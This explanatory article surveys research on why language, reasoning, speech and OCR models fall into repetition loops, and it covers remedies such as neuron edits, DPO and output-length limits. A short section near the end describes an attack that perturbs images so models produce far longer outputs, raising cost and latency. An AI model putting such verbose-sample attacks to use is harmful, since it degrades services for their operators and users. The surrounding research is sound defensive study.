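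The most thorough test gave the most discouraging results. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) permanently edited the weights of Google's Gemma 4 models, which often loop when producing long factual lists. In one list of the 88 constellations, the smallest model named the first 47 mostly correctly and then gave "Volans" for every remaining entry, while the numbering continued normally. Reversing the sign of one neuron's output eliminated every loop on the prompts they had used to choose that neuron. They then tested the edits with new random seeds on four reworded prompts and two new ones.

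| Model | Edit | Loops on original prompts (of 128) | Loops on held-out prompts (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1 neuron | 13 → 0 | 6 → 4 |
| E2B | 2 neurons | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 26B | 3 experts (blocks of neurons) | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

The one-neuron edit stopped five of the six held-out loops but caused three new ones. For the 26B model, random edits of the same size worked about as well as the chosen one. The ranking of neurons varied greatly from one loop to the next, even with the same model and prompt. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore don't claim to have found a general loop circuit.

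Different parts of a model may matter for entering a loop and for staying in it. In E2B, layers 13 to 15 had the strongest effect on the probability of the next token in an established loop, but the edits that worked best to prevent the model from entering a loop were earlier, in layers 10 and 12.

Removing repetition doesn't necessarily let a model finish. In Qwen3.5-4B, an edit to 100 neurons removed the repetition from 111 of 181 repetitive outputs. Only 57 of those 111 then ended on their own, and the other 54 still ran to the length limit.

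### Training data or the trained network

Self-reinforcement can't explain the first repetition. Poor input can trigger it, but models also loop on clean prompts. Researchers disagree about whether the main cause is the training data or the trained network.

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blame language itself. They analyse a simplified model that sees only the previous word, and define the inflow of a word w as:

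inflow(w) = [sum of P(w | v) over all words v]

When many words make the same next word likely, the text keeps coming back to it and can then take the same route again, as in their example "but I like it but I like it". Their overall measure of repetition adds up loops of every length k:

R = [sum over k = 1, 2, 3, ... of tr(B^(2k)) / (ζn)^k]

B is a table of the probabilities that one word follows another, leaving out the end token. The term tr(B^(2k)) adds up the probabilities of being back at the starting word after 2k steps, enough to go round a loop of k words twice. On average, ζn different words can follow a given word, so there are roughly (ζn)^k possible sequences of the next k words. Greedy decoding allows only one next word, so ζn is 1 and R can be infinite. A more probable end token makes the entries of B smaller, which reduces R.

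Fu and colleagues tested the idea by merging high-inflow pairs of words into single tokens, which reduced repetition in both translation and language modelling. But their theory uses a simplified model in which each word depends only on the one before it. Repetition can't reinforce itself in such a model, because a word is as probable in the fortieth copy as in the second. Their extension to real models assumes that the probabilities differ from the simplified ones only by small random amounts, whereas Xu's experiment found a large and systematic rise as text repeats. The theory therefore explains how text returns to an earlier point better than it explains why the text then keeps repeating the same sequence.

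In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) attribute repetitive output to repetition in the training data. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by the share of word pairs that were repeats, split each dataset into six equal parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and their output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training text.

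Sorting texts by repetition probably also sorts them by subject and style, which could affect the result. In another experiment, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using complete datasets. During training, they randomly hid repeated phrases from the attention heads, so the network had to predict the next word without them. This substantially reduced repetition in the output. They argue that earlier remedies, including Fu's merged words and Xu's training on artificial loops, also work by penalising repetition in the training data.

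They also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on different sets of instructions and answers, including the standard Alpaca collection and a set they built from Wikipedia text.

| Fine-tuning data | Repeated word pairs in the data | Repeated word pairs in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia | 10.3% | 54.1% |

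This suggests that learning to follow instructions doesn't prevent repetition unless the training examples contain little of it. But Alpaca's answers are also mostly short, so a model trained on them may repeat itself less simply because it stops sooner.

The evidence that the network causes repetition comes from its copying heads and neurons. This explanation is partly compatible with the one based on training data, because a network learns to copy from its data. If training hides the earlier copy of a phrase, the network is less likely to develop copying heads, so the experiment with hidden phrases could support either explanation. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, cites earlier work that links the two directly, showing that the frequency of repeated word pairs in training data affects whether induction heads form and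 that repeated training data can damage them.

If training data alone explained repetition, models trained on the same text should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga tested this in a census of 17 existing models. Each run starts with two random tokens, adds the model's most probable next token, keeps only the last two tokens, and repeats. In some runs, the model eventually repeats a single token forever. The table compares 96 runs from each of four similarly sized models trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text.

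| Model | Most common endpoint | Runs that ended there | Runs that ended in a self-repeating token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | newline | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | "side" | 46% | 5% |
| RWKV-4-169M | newline | 47% | 0% |
| Mamba-130M | "The" | 57% | 0% |

The models share their training data and are about the same size. Pythia and RWKV reached the newline about equally often, but only Pythia stayed there. Larger versions of Pythia and GPT-Neo differed in the same way. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training data determine where a run goes, while something in the trained network determines whether it stays.

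This is evidence against data as a complete explanation, but it can't overturn Li's experiments, which changed the training data and measured the effect. Vera Zúñiga only compared finished models, which also differed in their tokenizers, training schedules and the order of their data. Among the model families trained on the Pile, only Pythia had a large share of runs that settled on a self-repeating token (more than a third at every size), so the contrast may reflect Pythia more than models in general. The test also doesn't use normal text. When the model could see 16 tokens instead of two, the self-repeating endpoints disappeared in four of six models, and a prompt of only nine tokens could change the result completely.

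The census is evidence against inflow as the specific cause. In 12 of 13 models, the most common endpoint was among the top 10% of tokens by inflow, but common tokens generally have high inflow. Compared with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, the endpoint had unusually high inflow in only one model. Li and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion using a different method.

### Loops in reasoning models

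Reasoning models backtrack and check their work, so they often have good reasons to return to an earlier point. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, and counted a response as looping if any run of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

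Every model looped at low temperature. DeepSeek had trained several Qwen models on its own reasoning model's output, and the version with 1.5 billion parameters looped 76% of the time, compared with 37% for the one with 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, although QwQ-32B, the model whose output it was trained on, looped in only 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest.

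A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore trace loops to errors in learning, and show how such errors can arise. Suppose the training examples take an easy step back with probability p and otherwise make progress. The right way forward differs from problem to problem, and the student can't tell which of n options is right. The best it can do is to spread the remaining probability evenly:

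P(step back) = p

P(each way forward) = (1 − p) / n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each way forward has probability 0.14, while stepping back has probability 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore makes the student step back every time, even though the teacher goes forward 70% of the time. Small transformers that Pipis and colleagues trained on a path-finding puzzle with these numbers looped at low temperature.

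In a real example, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to pair letters into words and work out a probability. It started well, but then kept restating how to form a word until it was repeating one sentence. QwQ-32B made substantial progress when it took over just before the final loop.

Another kind of error recurs because the model faces similar decisions more than once. If several steps are about equally good, a slight bias towards one can make the model choose it each time. On a problem about divisibility by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. Once the text begins to repeat, self-reinforcement makes either kind of loop harder to leave.

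Raising the temperature makes the model more likely to choose a different continuation. In these tests it removed most of the looping, but it didn't supply the missing knowledge. Accuracy in the five-way puzzle was still close to chance at higher temperatures, and the real student models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher even when they no longer looped. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap.

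A model can also repeat ideas without repeating its words. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences of looping responses into 200 groups by the model's internal state. The responses began to cycle through the same groups before any sentence recurred word for word.

Loops of statements usually started when the model couldn't solve a problem but kept trying. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became frequent just before the verbatim repetition, and the model's attention concentrated on them. Loops of digits more often started with a calculation whose written answer was very long. Both kinds of loop continued because the model tended to attend mainly to the very beginning of the text and the most recent tokens. Once the recent tokens are all part of a loop, little else influences the next token.

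Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks designed to provoke loops, such as long division, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The table shows how often some of the models looped.

| Model | Loops of digits | Loops of statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
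| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Duan and colleagues found that almost every kind of model produced loops of digits, while loops of statements occurred mainly in reasoning models. On AIME problems, no model they tested looped more than 10% of the time. That is far below Pipis's rates, but Duan and colleagues used less deterministic sampling and defined a loop differently.

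Duan and colleagues found no significant link between model size and looping, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that larger models within a family looped less. These findings can both be true. In Duan and colleagues' results, the looping rate for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models falls from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion, but for Qwen3 it stays at around 30% from 8 to 32 billion. Across families, a model's training seems to matter more than its size.

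An edit can suppress verbatim loops without resolving the impasse, as happened with Gemma 4. The unedited 31B model looped in five of eight attempts to list the episodes of *The Wire* with thinking enabled, and in none with it disabled. Lazaridis and colleagues found that, when they allowed longer outputs, their edits to the two larger models mostly replaced exact repetition with endless self-correction. One response used thousands of tokens on a single episode title and included a remark that it was looping. The model probably hadn't learned the title, and an edit against repetition couldn't supply it.

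### Larger and newer models

Most of the experiments on heads, neurons and features used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the specific components they identified are unlikely to carry over to larger ones. Lazaridis and colleagues needed one or two neurons in the smallest Gemma 4 model and more than a thousand in the largest, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that induction is more complicated in larger models. Such experiments also require access to a model's weights, so only the companies that make the leading closed models can run them on those models.

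Self-reinforcement probably carries over to other models. It appears in models of very different ages and designs, and shows no sign of weakening as models get larger. In Mahaut and Franzon's tests, the probability of continuing a loop rose more sharply in larger Pythia models, although they ran the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, at reduced precision.

Larger models seem to enter loops less often, but the improvement is uneven. The share of natural prompts that led to repetition fell from 98.9% in the smallest Pythia model to 82.5% at 1.4 billion parameters, and was still 83.1% at 6.9 billion. Li and colleagues found that repetition in the OPT family fell steeply up to 6.7 billion parameters but improved little beyond that. Even OPT-66B remained highly repetitive with greedy decoding. These are all older models without instruction tuning, so their rates are weak evidence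 about current chat models.

The closed models in Duan's study are closer to current ones, though they date from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 never looped on the AIME problems or on a sample of general graduate-level questions, yet they looped on about one in twenty LoopBench tasks. Loops had become rare for these models on ordinary hard problems, but some kinds of task could still cause them.

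## How poor audio, images and text lead to runaway output

A common explanation for loops in speech and document models is poor input. On this account, the decoder relies on both evidence from the input and patterns it has learned from text. When the evidence is weak, the learned patterns determine the output. These patterns favour fluent or repeated text over stopping, so the output runs on.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) gives this explanation for Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recognition model. Experiments support most of it, but they also show that missing evidence usually leads to a short invented sentence that ends normally, so a loop must have an additional cause.

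### How far a decoder relies on habit

The clearest test uses images of pages. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses the image of a page into a limited number of vectors before its decoder writes the text. They made clean images of English pages and then changed the words. One version replaced some words with absurd ones, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly", and another used random strings of letters throughout. The table gives the model's precision at three settings, of which Tiny uses the fewest vectors and Base the most.

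| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal English | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Some absurd words | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Random letters | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

The absurd words lowered the score by 11 points at the Tiny setting and by less than one at Base, so the decoder relied more on learned word patterns when it had less visual information. When Liang and colleagues scrambled "repeated" into "eepetadr", the decoder wrote "expected". Random letters caused errors at every setting, although they were legible. PaddleOCR-v5, an older type of system that recognises characters without language modelling, scored 89.5% on them.

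These errors are wrong words rather than loops, so they show that a decoder fills gaps in its input with likely text, but not that it has trouble stopping.

### Words from silence

A recording without speech contains no evidence for any word, so its correct transcript is empty. Zolkepli tested three OpenAI versions of Whisper and two that the developer Mesolitica had fine-tuned for Malay. The first three columns of figures show how often each model wrote words for clips without speech. The last column shows how many spoken phrases each model recovered from a separate set of clips.

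| Model | Room tone | Music | Other sounds | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 63.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| Whisper turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malay large-v2 | 35.7% | 69.7% | 76.0% | 31.3% |
| Malay turbo | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 41.1% |

Small differences in the room tone column mean little because it covers only 42 clips. The three OpenAI models produced output for every clip, if a lone full stop counts as output. The Malay versions, whose training included audio without speech, return no text more often but also miss much more real speech.

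The text Whisper makes up is mostly stock phrases. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran large-v3 on 301,317 audio files without speech, including noise and silence. The model produced text for 40.3% of them, and "thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up over a third of the results. "Thanks for watching" probably comes from video subtitles in the training data. The overall rate is well below Zolkepli's, perhaps partly because Barański and colleagues kept the default safeguards in OpenAI's software. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, which can also run Whisper, lacks several of these safeguards.

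Loops were much rarer than invented phrases. Barański and colleagues found them in 9.1% of the invented transcripts, or 3.7% of all files. Zolkepli also collected 4,421 real-world clips in which a speech detector found no voice. Large-v3 wrote words for 99.9% of these, but only 0.8% led to a loop, defined as a run of at least six repeated tokens. In most cases, the decoder invented text but stopped soon afterwards.

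### Repetition as a fallback

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) describe invention and repetition as fallbacks that a model uses when it lacks the information to continue. They gave models the beginnings of lists that called for more items than exist, such as a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. With greedy decoding, the models typically gave correct answers first, then invented ones, and finally repeated earlier items.

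The same order appeared across models. Small models in the Pythia family mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones invented more. Longer training and instruction tuning also made models repeat less and invent more. Raising the temperature also made the largest Pythia model repeat fewer items and invent more, and it gave fewer correct answers.

Few of the models stopped when they should have. When Ivgi and colleagues asked about people who don't exist, the Pythia models never declined to answer. When the researchers told instruction-tuned models to give only facts they were sure of and stop when they ran out, nearly all of the models invented even more facts. Llama 3 70B was a partial exception in the main tests, since it often ended early or changed the subject.

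A prompt that demands 25 items leaves a model little room to stop, so Ivgi and colleagues also tested prompts that didn't specify a number. Larger Pythia models still repeated fewer items than smaller ones (9.7 versus 16.4) and invented more (6.2 versus 2.9).

This doesn't prove that poor audio works the same way. The models in the study lacked knowledge, whereas a speech model with a noisy recording lacks evidence. Ivgi and colleagues also counted any repeated list item, a much milder fault than an endless loop, and their models are now old. But later results fit the idea. For example, Gemma 4's list of constellations was mostly correct until it began repeating "Volans".

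Zolkepli's comparison of large-v3 and turbo fits too. Turbo has four decoder layers instead of 32, so it should be more likely to repeat where large-v3 invents. The two models wrote words for room tone about equally often, but they behaved very differently on 1,440 clips in which a sound or word occurred a known number of times. Zolkepli measured:

repeat ratio = repeats in the transcript / repeats in the recording

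The 95th percentile of this ratio was 1.00 for large-v3 and 18.3 for turbo, so one turbo transcript in 20 had at least 18 times as many repeats as the recording. At that ratio, a "yes" spoken three times would appear about 55 times. The two Malay versions reached 55.0 and 73.3, even though one of them left out the repeated speech entirely on 58% of the clips. A model can therefore stop too early on most recordings and still produce runaway output on a few.

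### Speech surrounded by noise

Loops become much more common when a recording contains both speech and a long stretch without it. Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings, about ten seconds long on average, and added sounds such as machinery or animal noises before the speech, after it, or on both sides. They counted transcripts that looped or contained a known stock phrase. The last column below is the product of their two figures, which gives loops as a share of all files.

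| Length of each added sound | Loop or stock phrase | Share of these with a loop | Loops among all files |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | – | 0% |
| 1 second | 0.3% | 86.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 11.9% | 78.7% | 9% |
| 20 seconds | 27.8% | 79.6% | 22% |
| 30 seconds | 44.5% | 76.2% | 34% |

The rate starts at zero because Barański and colleagues chose recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. But with 30 seconds of added sound, about a third of the transcripts looped, compared with 3.7% for the files that contained no speech.

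This is probably because the speech gives the decoder text to repeat, and the noise that follows contains no new words to interrupt the repetition. Once repetition starts, each repeat makes another more likely. Loops appeared in about 6% of files with added silence, compared with 17% of those with added sounds. Laying noise over the speech itself made little difference, at least at the moderate volume in this test.

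Some of the effect may come from Whisper's software instead. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, and Barański and colleagues found that errors rose clearly once a file exceeded that length. They suspect that the extra rules the software applies to longer files cause the rise. Beam search didn't help. When it kept five partial texts instead of one, about 15% of files still had loops, and stock phrases became about three times as common.

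The best evidence that non-speech sounds caused Whisper's errors came from removing them. When Barański and colleagues added a new set of sounds to speech, Whisper produced loops or stock phrases in 21.3% of files, and its word error rate (WER) was 104.8%. They then used a voice activity detector, which finds the parts of a recording that contain speech, and gave Whisper only those parts. Loops and stock phrases fell to 0.2% of files and the WER to 8.0%.

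Pauses in ordinary speech can also lead Whisper to invent text. Zolkepli cites a study by Koenecke and colleagues that used more than 13,000 clips from a collection of recordings on aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences, and the rate was higher for speakers who paused longer. Keung and colleagues found in 2020 that unfamiliar kinds of speech can also cause runaway transcripts.

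### Teaching a speech model to write nothing

A voice activity detector works around the problem without changing the model. The obvious alternative is to train the model on clips without speech, each paired with an empty transcript. But the model may then learn to write less even when a recording contains speech, as the Malay versions apparently did.

Zolkepli therefore added training clips in which the phrases Whisper tends to invent are actually spoken, so that the model would use the sound to decide whether a phrase such as "thank you for watching" belongs in the transcript. Zolkepli merged public lists of 40,891 invented phrases in 100 languages, kept those with at least two recorded occurrences, and generated synthetic speech for them, producing 22,845 clips.

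Zolkepli then fine-tuned large-v3 with 33 different settings, each with and without the spoken phrases. Models trained with the phrases wrote fewer words for real clips without speech in 31 of the 33 pairs, and recovered spoken phrases better in 32. The table shows the pair that includes the model Zolkepli considers best.

| Measure | Original large-v3 | Without spoken phrases | With spoken phrases |
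|---|---|---|---|
| Words written for real clips without speech | 99.9% | 15.0% | 47.8% |
| Loops on the same clips | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 51.1% | 82.7% |
| WER on English audiobooks | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Character error rate across 58 languages | 30.5% | 68.0% | 39.8% |

This is one of the two pairs in which the model without the phrases was quieter. It was quieter here because it missed about half of the real phrases. The model with the phrases also wrote words for only one in 42 room-tone clips (2.4%), down from 61.9%.

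The experiment doesn't show that the choice of phrases matters. Adding them also reduced the share of training clips with an empty transcript from 77% to 47%, so the same amount of other speech might have helped too. Zolkepli regards this change as part of how the method works. In other languages, every fine-tuned model did worse than the original.

The results depended heavily on which parts of the network Zolkepli trained. When he trained only the attention layers, the model still wrote words for at least 76% of the real clips without speech, whatever the settings. Training the feed-forward layers as well lowered the rate in all 15 matched comparisons, but only when the training data included the spoken phrases.

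The remedy did little for loops on audio without speech. Loops were already rare on those clips, and adding the phrases reduced them in only six of the 33 pairs. A model may learn when to write nothing and still loop once it starts writing.

### Long recordings and conversations

Evidence can also become weak when a recording is very long, because the decoder has to find the right few seconds in it. *ChronosAudio* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 audio models on synthetic speech with little background noise. Its transcription score combines word accuracy with similarity of meaning. Eight open models averaged 28.1 on recordings of up to five minutes and zero on recordings of ten to 20 minutes. Gemini 3.0 Pro fell from 45.8 to 13.9.

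Gemini 3.0 Pro's score for summaries fell much less, from 81.2 to 70.3. The model could apparently still use the content of a long recording, but had trouble following it word by word. In three open models that Luo and colleagues examined more closely, attention was sharply focused at the start of a recording and spread out towards the end. In one of their examples, a model fell into a loop when asked for the last word of a recording. This confirms that long audio can lead to a loop, but a single example can't establish how often that happens.

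Full-duplex speech models, which listen and speak at the same time, have a similar problem in conversation. These models produce a token for every short frame of sound, even while the other person is talking, so they fill their context within minutes. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, played 40 recorded human conversations to several such models for up to an hour each. Moshi became repetitive in 65% of runs and PersonaPlex in 90%. One model kept saying "you go back to your normal life". Every run of both models eventually turned into gibberish.

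The main cause was the loss of the first entry in the models' memory, not the recordings. Moshi and PersonaPlex keep only about the most recent four minutes in memory and discard the oldest entry each time a new one arrives. Kim and colleagues found that the first entry was essential, probably because it was always present during training. When they kept that entry in memory, the gibberish disappeared and the share of Moshi runs without repetition rose from 35% to 90%.

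The models' own earlier words accounted for some of the remaining repetition. Kim and colleagues inserted the word "purple" into a model's recent output and counted how often the model produced it in the next 20 seconds. The more copies they inserted, the more often the word appeared.

### Scanned pages

Researchers who work on document models often call repetitive, runaway output "text degeneration". *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), a report on one such model, says degeneration typically appears when the input is uncertain or unlike the training data. During reinforcement learning, the developers gave no reward to outputs that were too long or ended in a repeated fragment.

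In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) measured how often runaway output occurs. They ran many models on the same 496 pages of Brazilian Portuguese, which included print, handwriting and legal documents. They counted an output as degenerate if it reached the 8,192-token limit and contained repeated text. Among the models they had not trained, the rate was 22.0% for DeepSeek-OCR, 11.7% for GLM-OCR and 5.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

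They then trained five models in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on correct transcripts. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. Wherever possible, Cardoso and colleagues used a looping output as the worse one. For each pair, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))])

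Here p is the probability the model now gives to a whole output, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the better transcript gains probability relative to the looping one. Ordinary fine-tuning only shows the model correct transcripts, so it never directly penalises a loop.

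| Model | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% |

DPO reduced the rate in all five models, but the lowest rates are based on very few pages. Nanonets had the largest relative improvement, from eight pages to one. Supervised fine-tuning was less reliable and made the smaller Qwen model worse. A version that trains only a small number of added weights raised Gemma's rate to 52%.

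Training on similar pages usually helped, which fits the view that unfamiliar pages cause loops. But the rates are averages over all the pages, so they don't show whether damaged pages caused more loops than clean ones. The evidence that poor input triggers loops is therefore weaker for documents than for speech.

Cardoso and colleagues also found that one looping request can nearly double the computing time for a group of requests, because it takes up memory that the others need.

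### Translations and failed tool calls

Poor text can also lead to repetition. A translation model may repeat a word or phrase that has no counterpart in the source, which translation researchers call an oscillatory hallucination. Given a garbled sentence, for example, the decoder might produce one plausible phrase and repeat it until it reaches the length limit. Barański and colleagues class hallucinations in both translation and speech recognition as false perceptions of the input. They cite overreliance on patterns from training, overconfidence and unreliable training data as causes. Translation models can also repeat themselves on ordinary sentences, as Fu and colleagues showed in their work on high-inflow words.

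With agents, the text that leads to runaway output can be entirely accurate. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as calling a search tool, and receives the result. The surrounding software, called the harness, adds each call and its result to the model's context. If a call fails, the context contains the call and an error message, which should make the model less likely to repeat the call.

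Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether it does, using this measure:

corrective gain = log P(failed call | context before the attempt) − log P(failed call | context after the failure)

A positive gain means that the record of the failure made the same call less likely. The gain was negative in all six small models that Gumaan tested. With four possible actions, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Greedy decoding reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the attempt, but never before it.

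To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the harness had received the call. The presence of the call in the context accounted for 83% of the effect, which suggests that the models were copying. When the task was to repair a program, the error message made the faulty code slightly less likely, but copying raised its likelihood by much more.

This explains why some obvious remedies failed. An instruction not to repeat the call made no useful difference. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again was even worse, with 2.6 times as many exact repeats, because it restored the context that had led to the mistake. Replacing the failed call with a description of what had gone wrong worked much better, removing 76% of the effect and all the exact repeats under greedy decoding.

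Gumaan created the failed calls by altering correct ones, such as by leaving out a required argument, so that every model faced the same test. The models might never have made those mistakes themselves. The figures therefore measure how strongly a recorded mistake leads a model to repeat it, not how often agents get stuck. The largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the copying effect was weaker in larger models.

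In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), the model Jev-1.13.0 chose the right tool in all 200 tests that required a single choice. But in the longer tasks that it failed, 48%, 88% and 77% of its steps on three benchmarks repeated an action it had already taken at least twice in the same situation. Repetition may have caused some of these failures, but an agent may also repeat itself because it has already failed to find a way forward.

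A limit on output length won't stop this kind of loop. Each call can be short and end with a normal end-of-sequence (EOS) token, so the harness has to limit the number of steps instead.

### From one model to the next

When one model's output becomes another's prompt, a fault can spread. Suppose a voice message contains ten seconds of speech followed by half a minute of street noise. Whisper transcribes the speech correctly and then repeats the last phrase 200 times. A second model is asked to summarise the transcript. It doesn't have the recording, so it can't tell whether the speaker said the phrase 200 times. It might ignore the copies, describe the speaker as agitated, or continue the loop through self-reinforcement.

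A shorter version of this cascade can happen within Whisper. By default, OpenAI's software gives the decoder the text from the previous window as context, so a loop in one window can become part of the prompt for the next, even if the speech there is clear.

In another part of their study, Kim and colleagues had a full-duplex model converse with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini received the recent dialogue, including any faulty replies, and wrote the next turn, which a speech synthesiser read to the full-duplex model. Moshi and PersonaPlex produced gibberish in at least 97.5% of these sessions, which lasted up to 20 minutes. But both models also collapsed when they listened to fixed recordings, so the exchange with Gemini can't have been the root cause.

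Faults can also pass from one model to another through training. Developers have trained several newer speech models on Whisper's transcripts, usually after filtering out text that Whisper invented. Zolkepli argues that this filtering removes the examples that would teach the new model to write nothing when nobody is speaking. The new model may therefore still invent text during silence, as Whisper does.

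### Loops on clean input

Poor input doesn't explain every loop, because Chen's mathematics problems and Kwon and Zou's short prompts led to loops without any noise or damage. In Zolkepli's tests, large-v3 looped on 0.9% of ordinary speech recordings in 58 languages, about the same as the 0.8% for clips without speech. Turbo looped on 4.7% of the ordinary recordings. Whisper can barely transcribe some of these languages, such as Amharic and Khmer, so some of the loops may come from unfamiliar speech rather than a general weakness.

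Models can also differ widely in how often they loop on the same input. Turbo looped on only 17.2% of the clips that Zolkepli had selected because large-v3 looped on them. On Cardoso and colleagues' pages, the looping rate ranged from 0.2% to 52% depending on the model and its training.

Worse input can even reduce repetition. Gumaan cites an experiment by Zenkri and Brock in which a robot-like agent had to solve a mechanical puzzle. Deliberately degrading its observations made it up to 2.85 times as successful, mainly because it got stuck repeating actions less often.

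Poor input can therefore trigger runaway output, but its effect depends on the model and the software around it. Removing noise from recordings is worthwhile, as the voice activity detector results show, but it can't prevent loops that arise without noise.

### Inputs designed to prevent stopping

An attacker can also create an input that keeps a model writing. In *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples*, Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024) altered images and videos too slightly for a person to notice. The models' outputs became about eight times as long for images and four times as long for videos. Energy use and response time rose roughly in proportion to length, so an attacker could use such inputs to slow down a service or increase its costs.

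In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues had full access to the models they attacked, which outsiders don't have for closed services. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones. The longer outputs contained invented details and weren't necessarily repetitive, so a detector that looks only for repetition could miss them. A length limit would still cap the computation used for each request.

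## Limiting output length by the length of the input

A fixed limit of a few thousand tokens will eventually stop a loop, but it is hundreds of times too high for a three-second voice message. A limit low enough for that message would cut off anyone who talks for ten minutes. The obvious improvement is to make the limit depend on the length of the input.

### Three kinds of limit

A fixed limit is the same for every input. If L is the largest number of tokens the model may produce and C is a constant, then:

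L = C

A ratio limit grows with the length of the input, n, and often has a constant allowance b on top. For audio and video, a duration-based limit uses the length in seconds, T, and a number of tokens per second, r:

L = a × n + b

L = r × T

A predicted limit starts from an estimate of how long this particular output should be. A separate model makes the estimate N from the input, and the developer multiplies it by a margin η, such as 1.3, to leave room for error:

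L = η × N

The difference matters for silence, which can set off a loop. A duration-based limit allows as much output for a minute of silence as for a minute of speech, whereas a good estimate of the output length for silence would be close to zero.

Translation toolkits use the a × n + b form. In *sequence_generator.py*, part of Meta's fairseq toolkit, the defaults are a = 0 and b = 200, so the limit is a fixed 200 tokens unless a developer changes them. PyText, another Meta toolkit, adds a ceiling for very long inputs. A comment in its code describes a quadratic formula, a × n² + b × n + c, but the code squares a instead of n. With a = 0.1 and a source of 100 tokens, the first term therefore adds one token instead of 1,000.

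The sample code in Useful Sensors' *moonshine base* limits Moonshine, a small speech recognition model for live transcription, to 6.5 tokens per second of audio, so a ten-second clip gets at most 65 tokens. According to a comment in the code, the limit is there to avoid "hallucination loops". The page for a newer version, *moonshine streaming tiny*, has the same figure. However, the code sets one limit for a whole batch, based on its longest clip. If a three-second clip shares a batch with a 30-second one, the shorter clip's limit is 195 tokens instead of 19, so a loop can run ten times as long. Grouping clips of similar length would avoid most of this excess.

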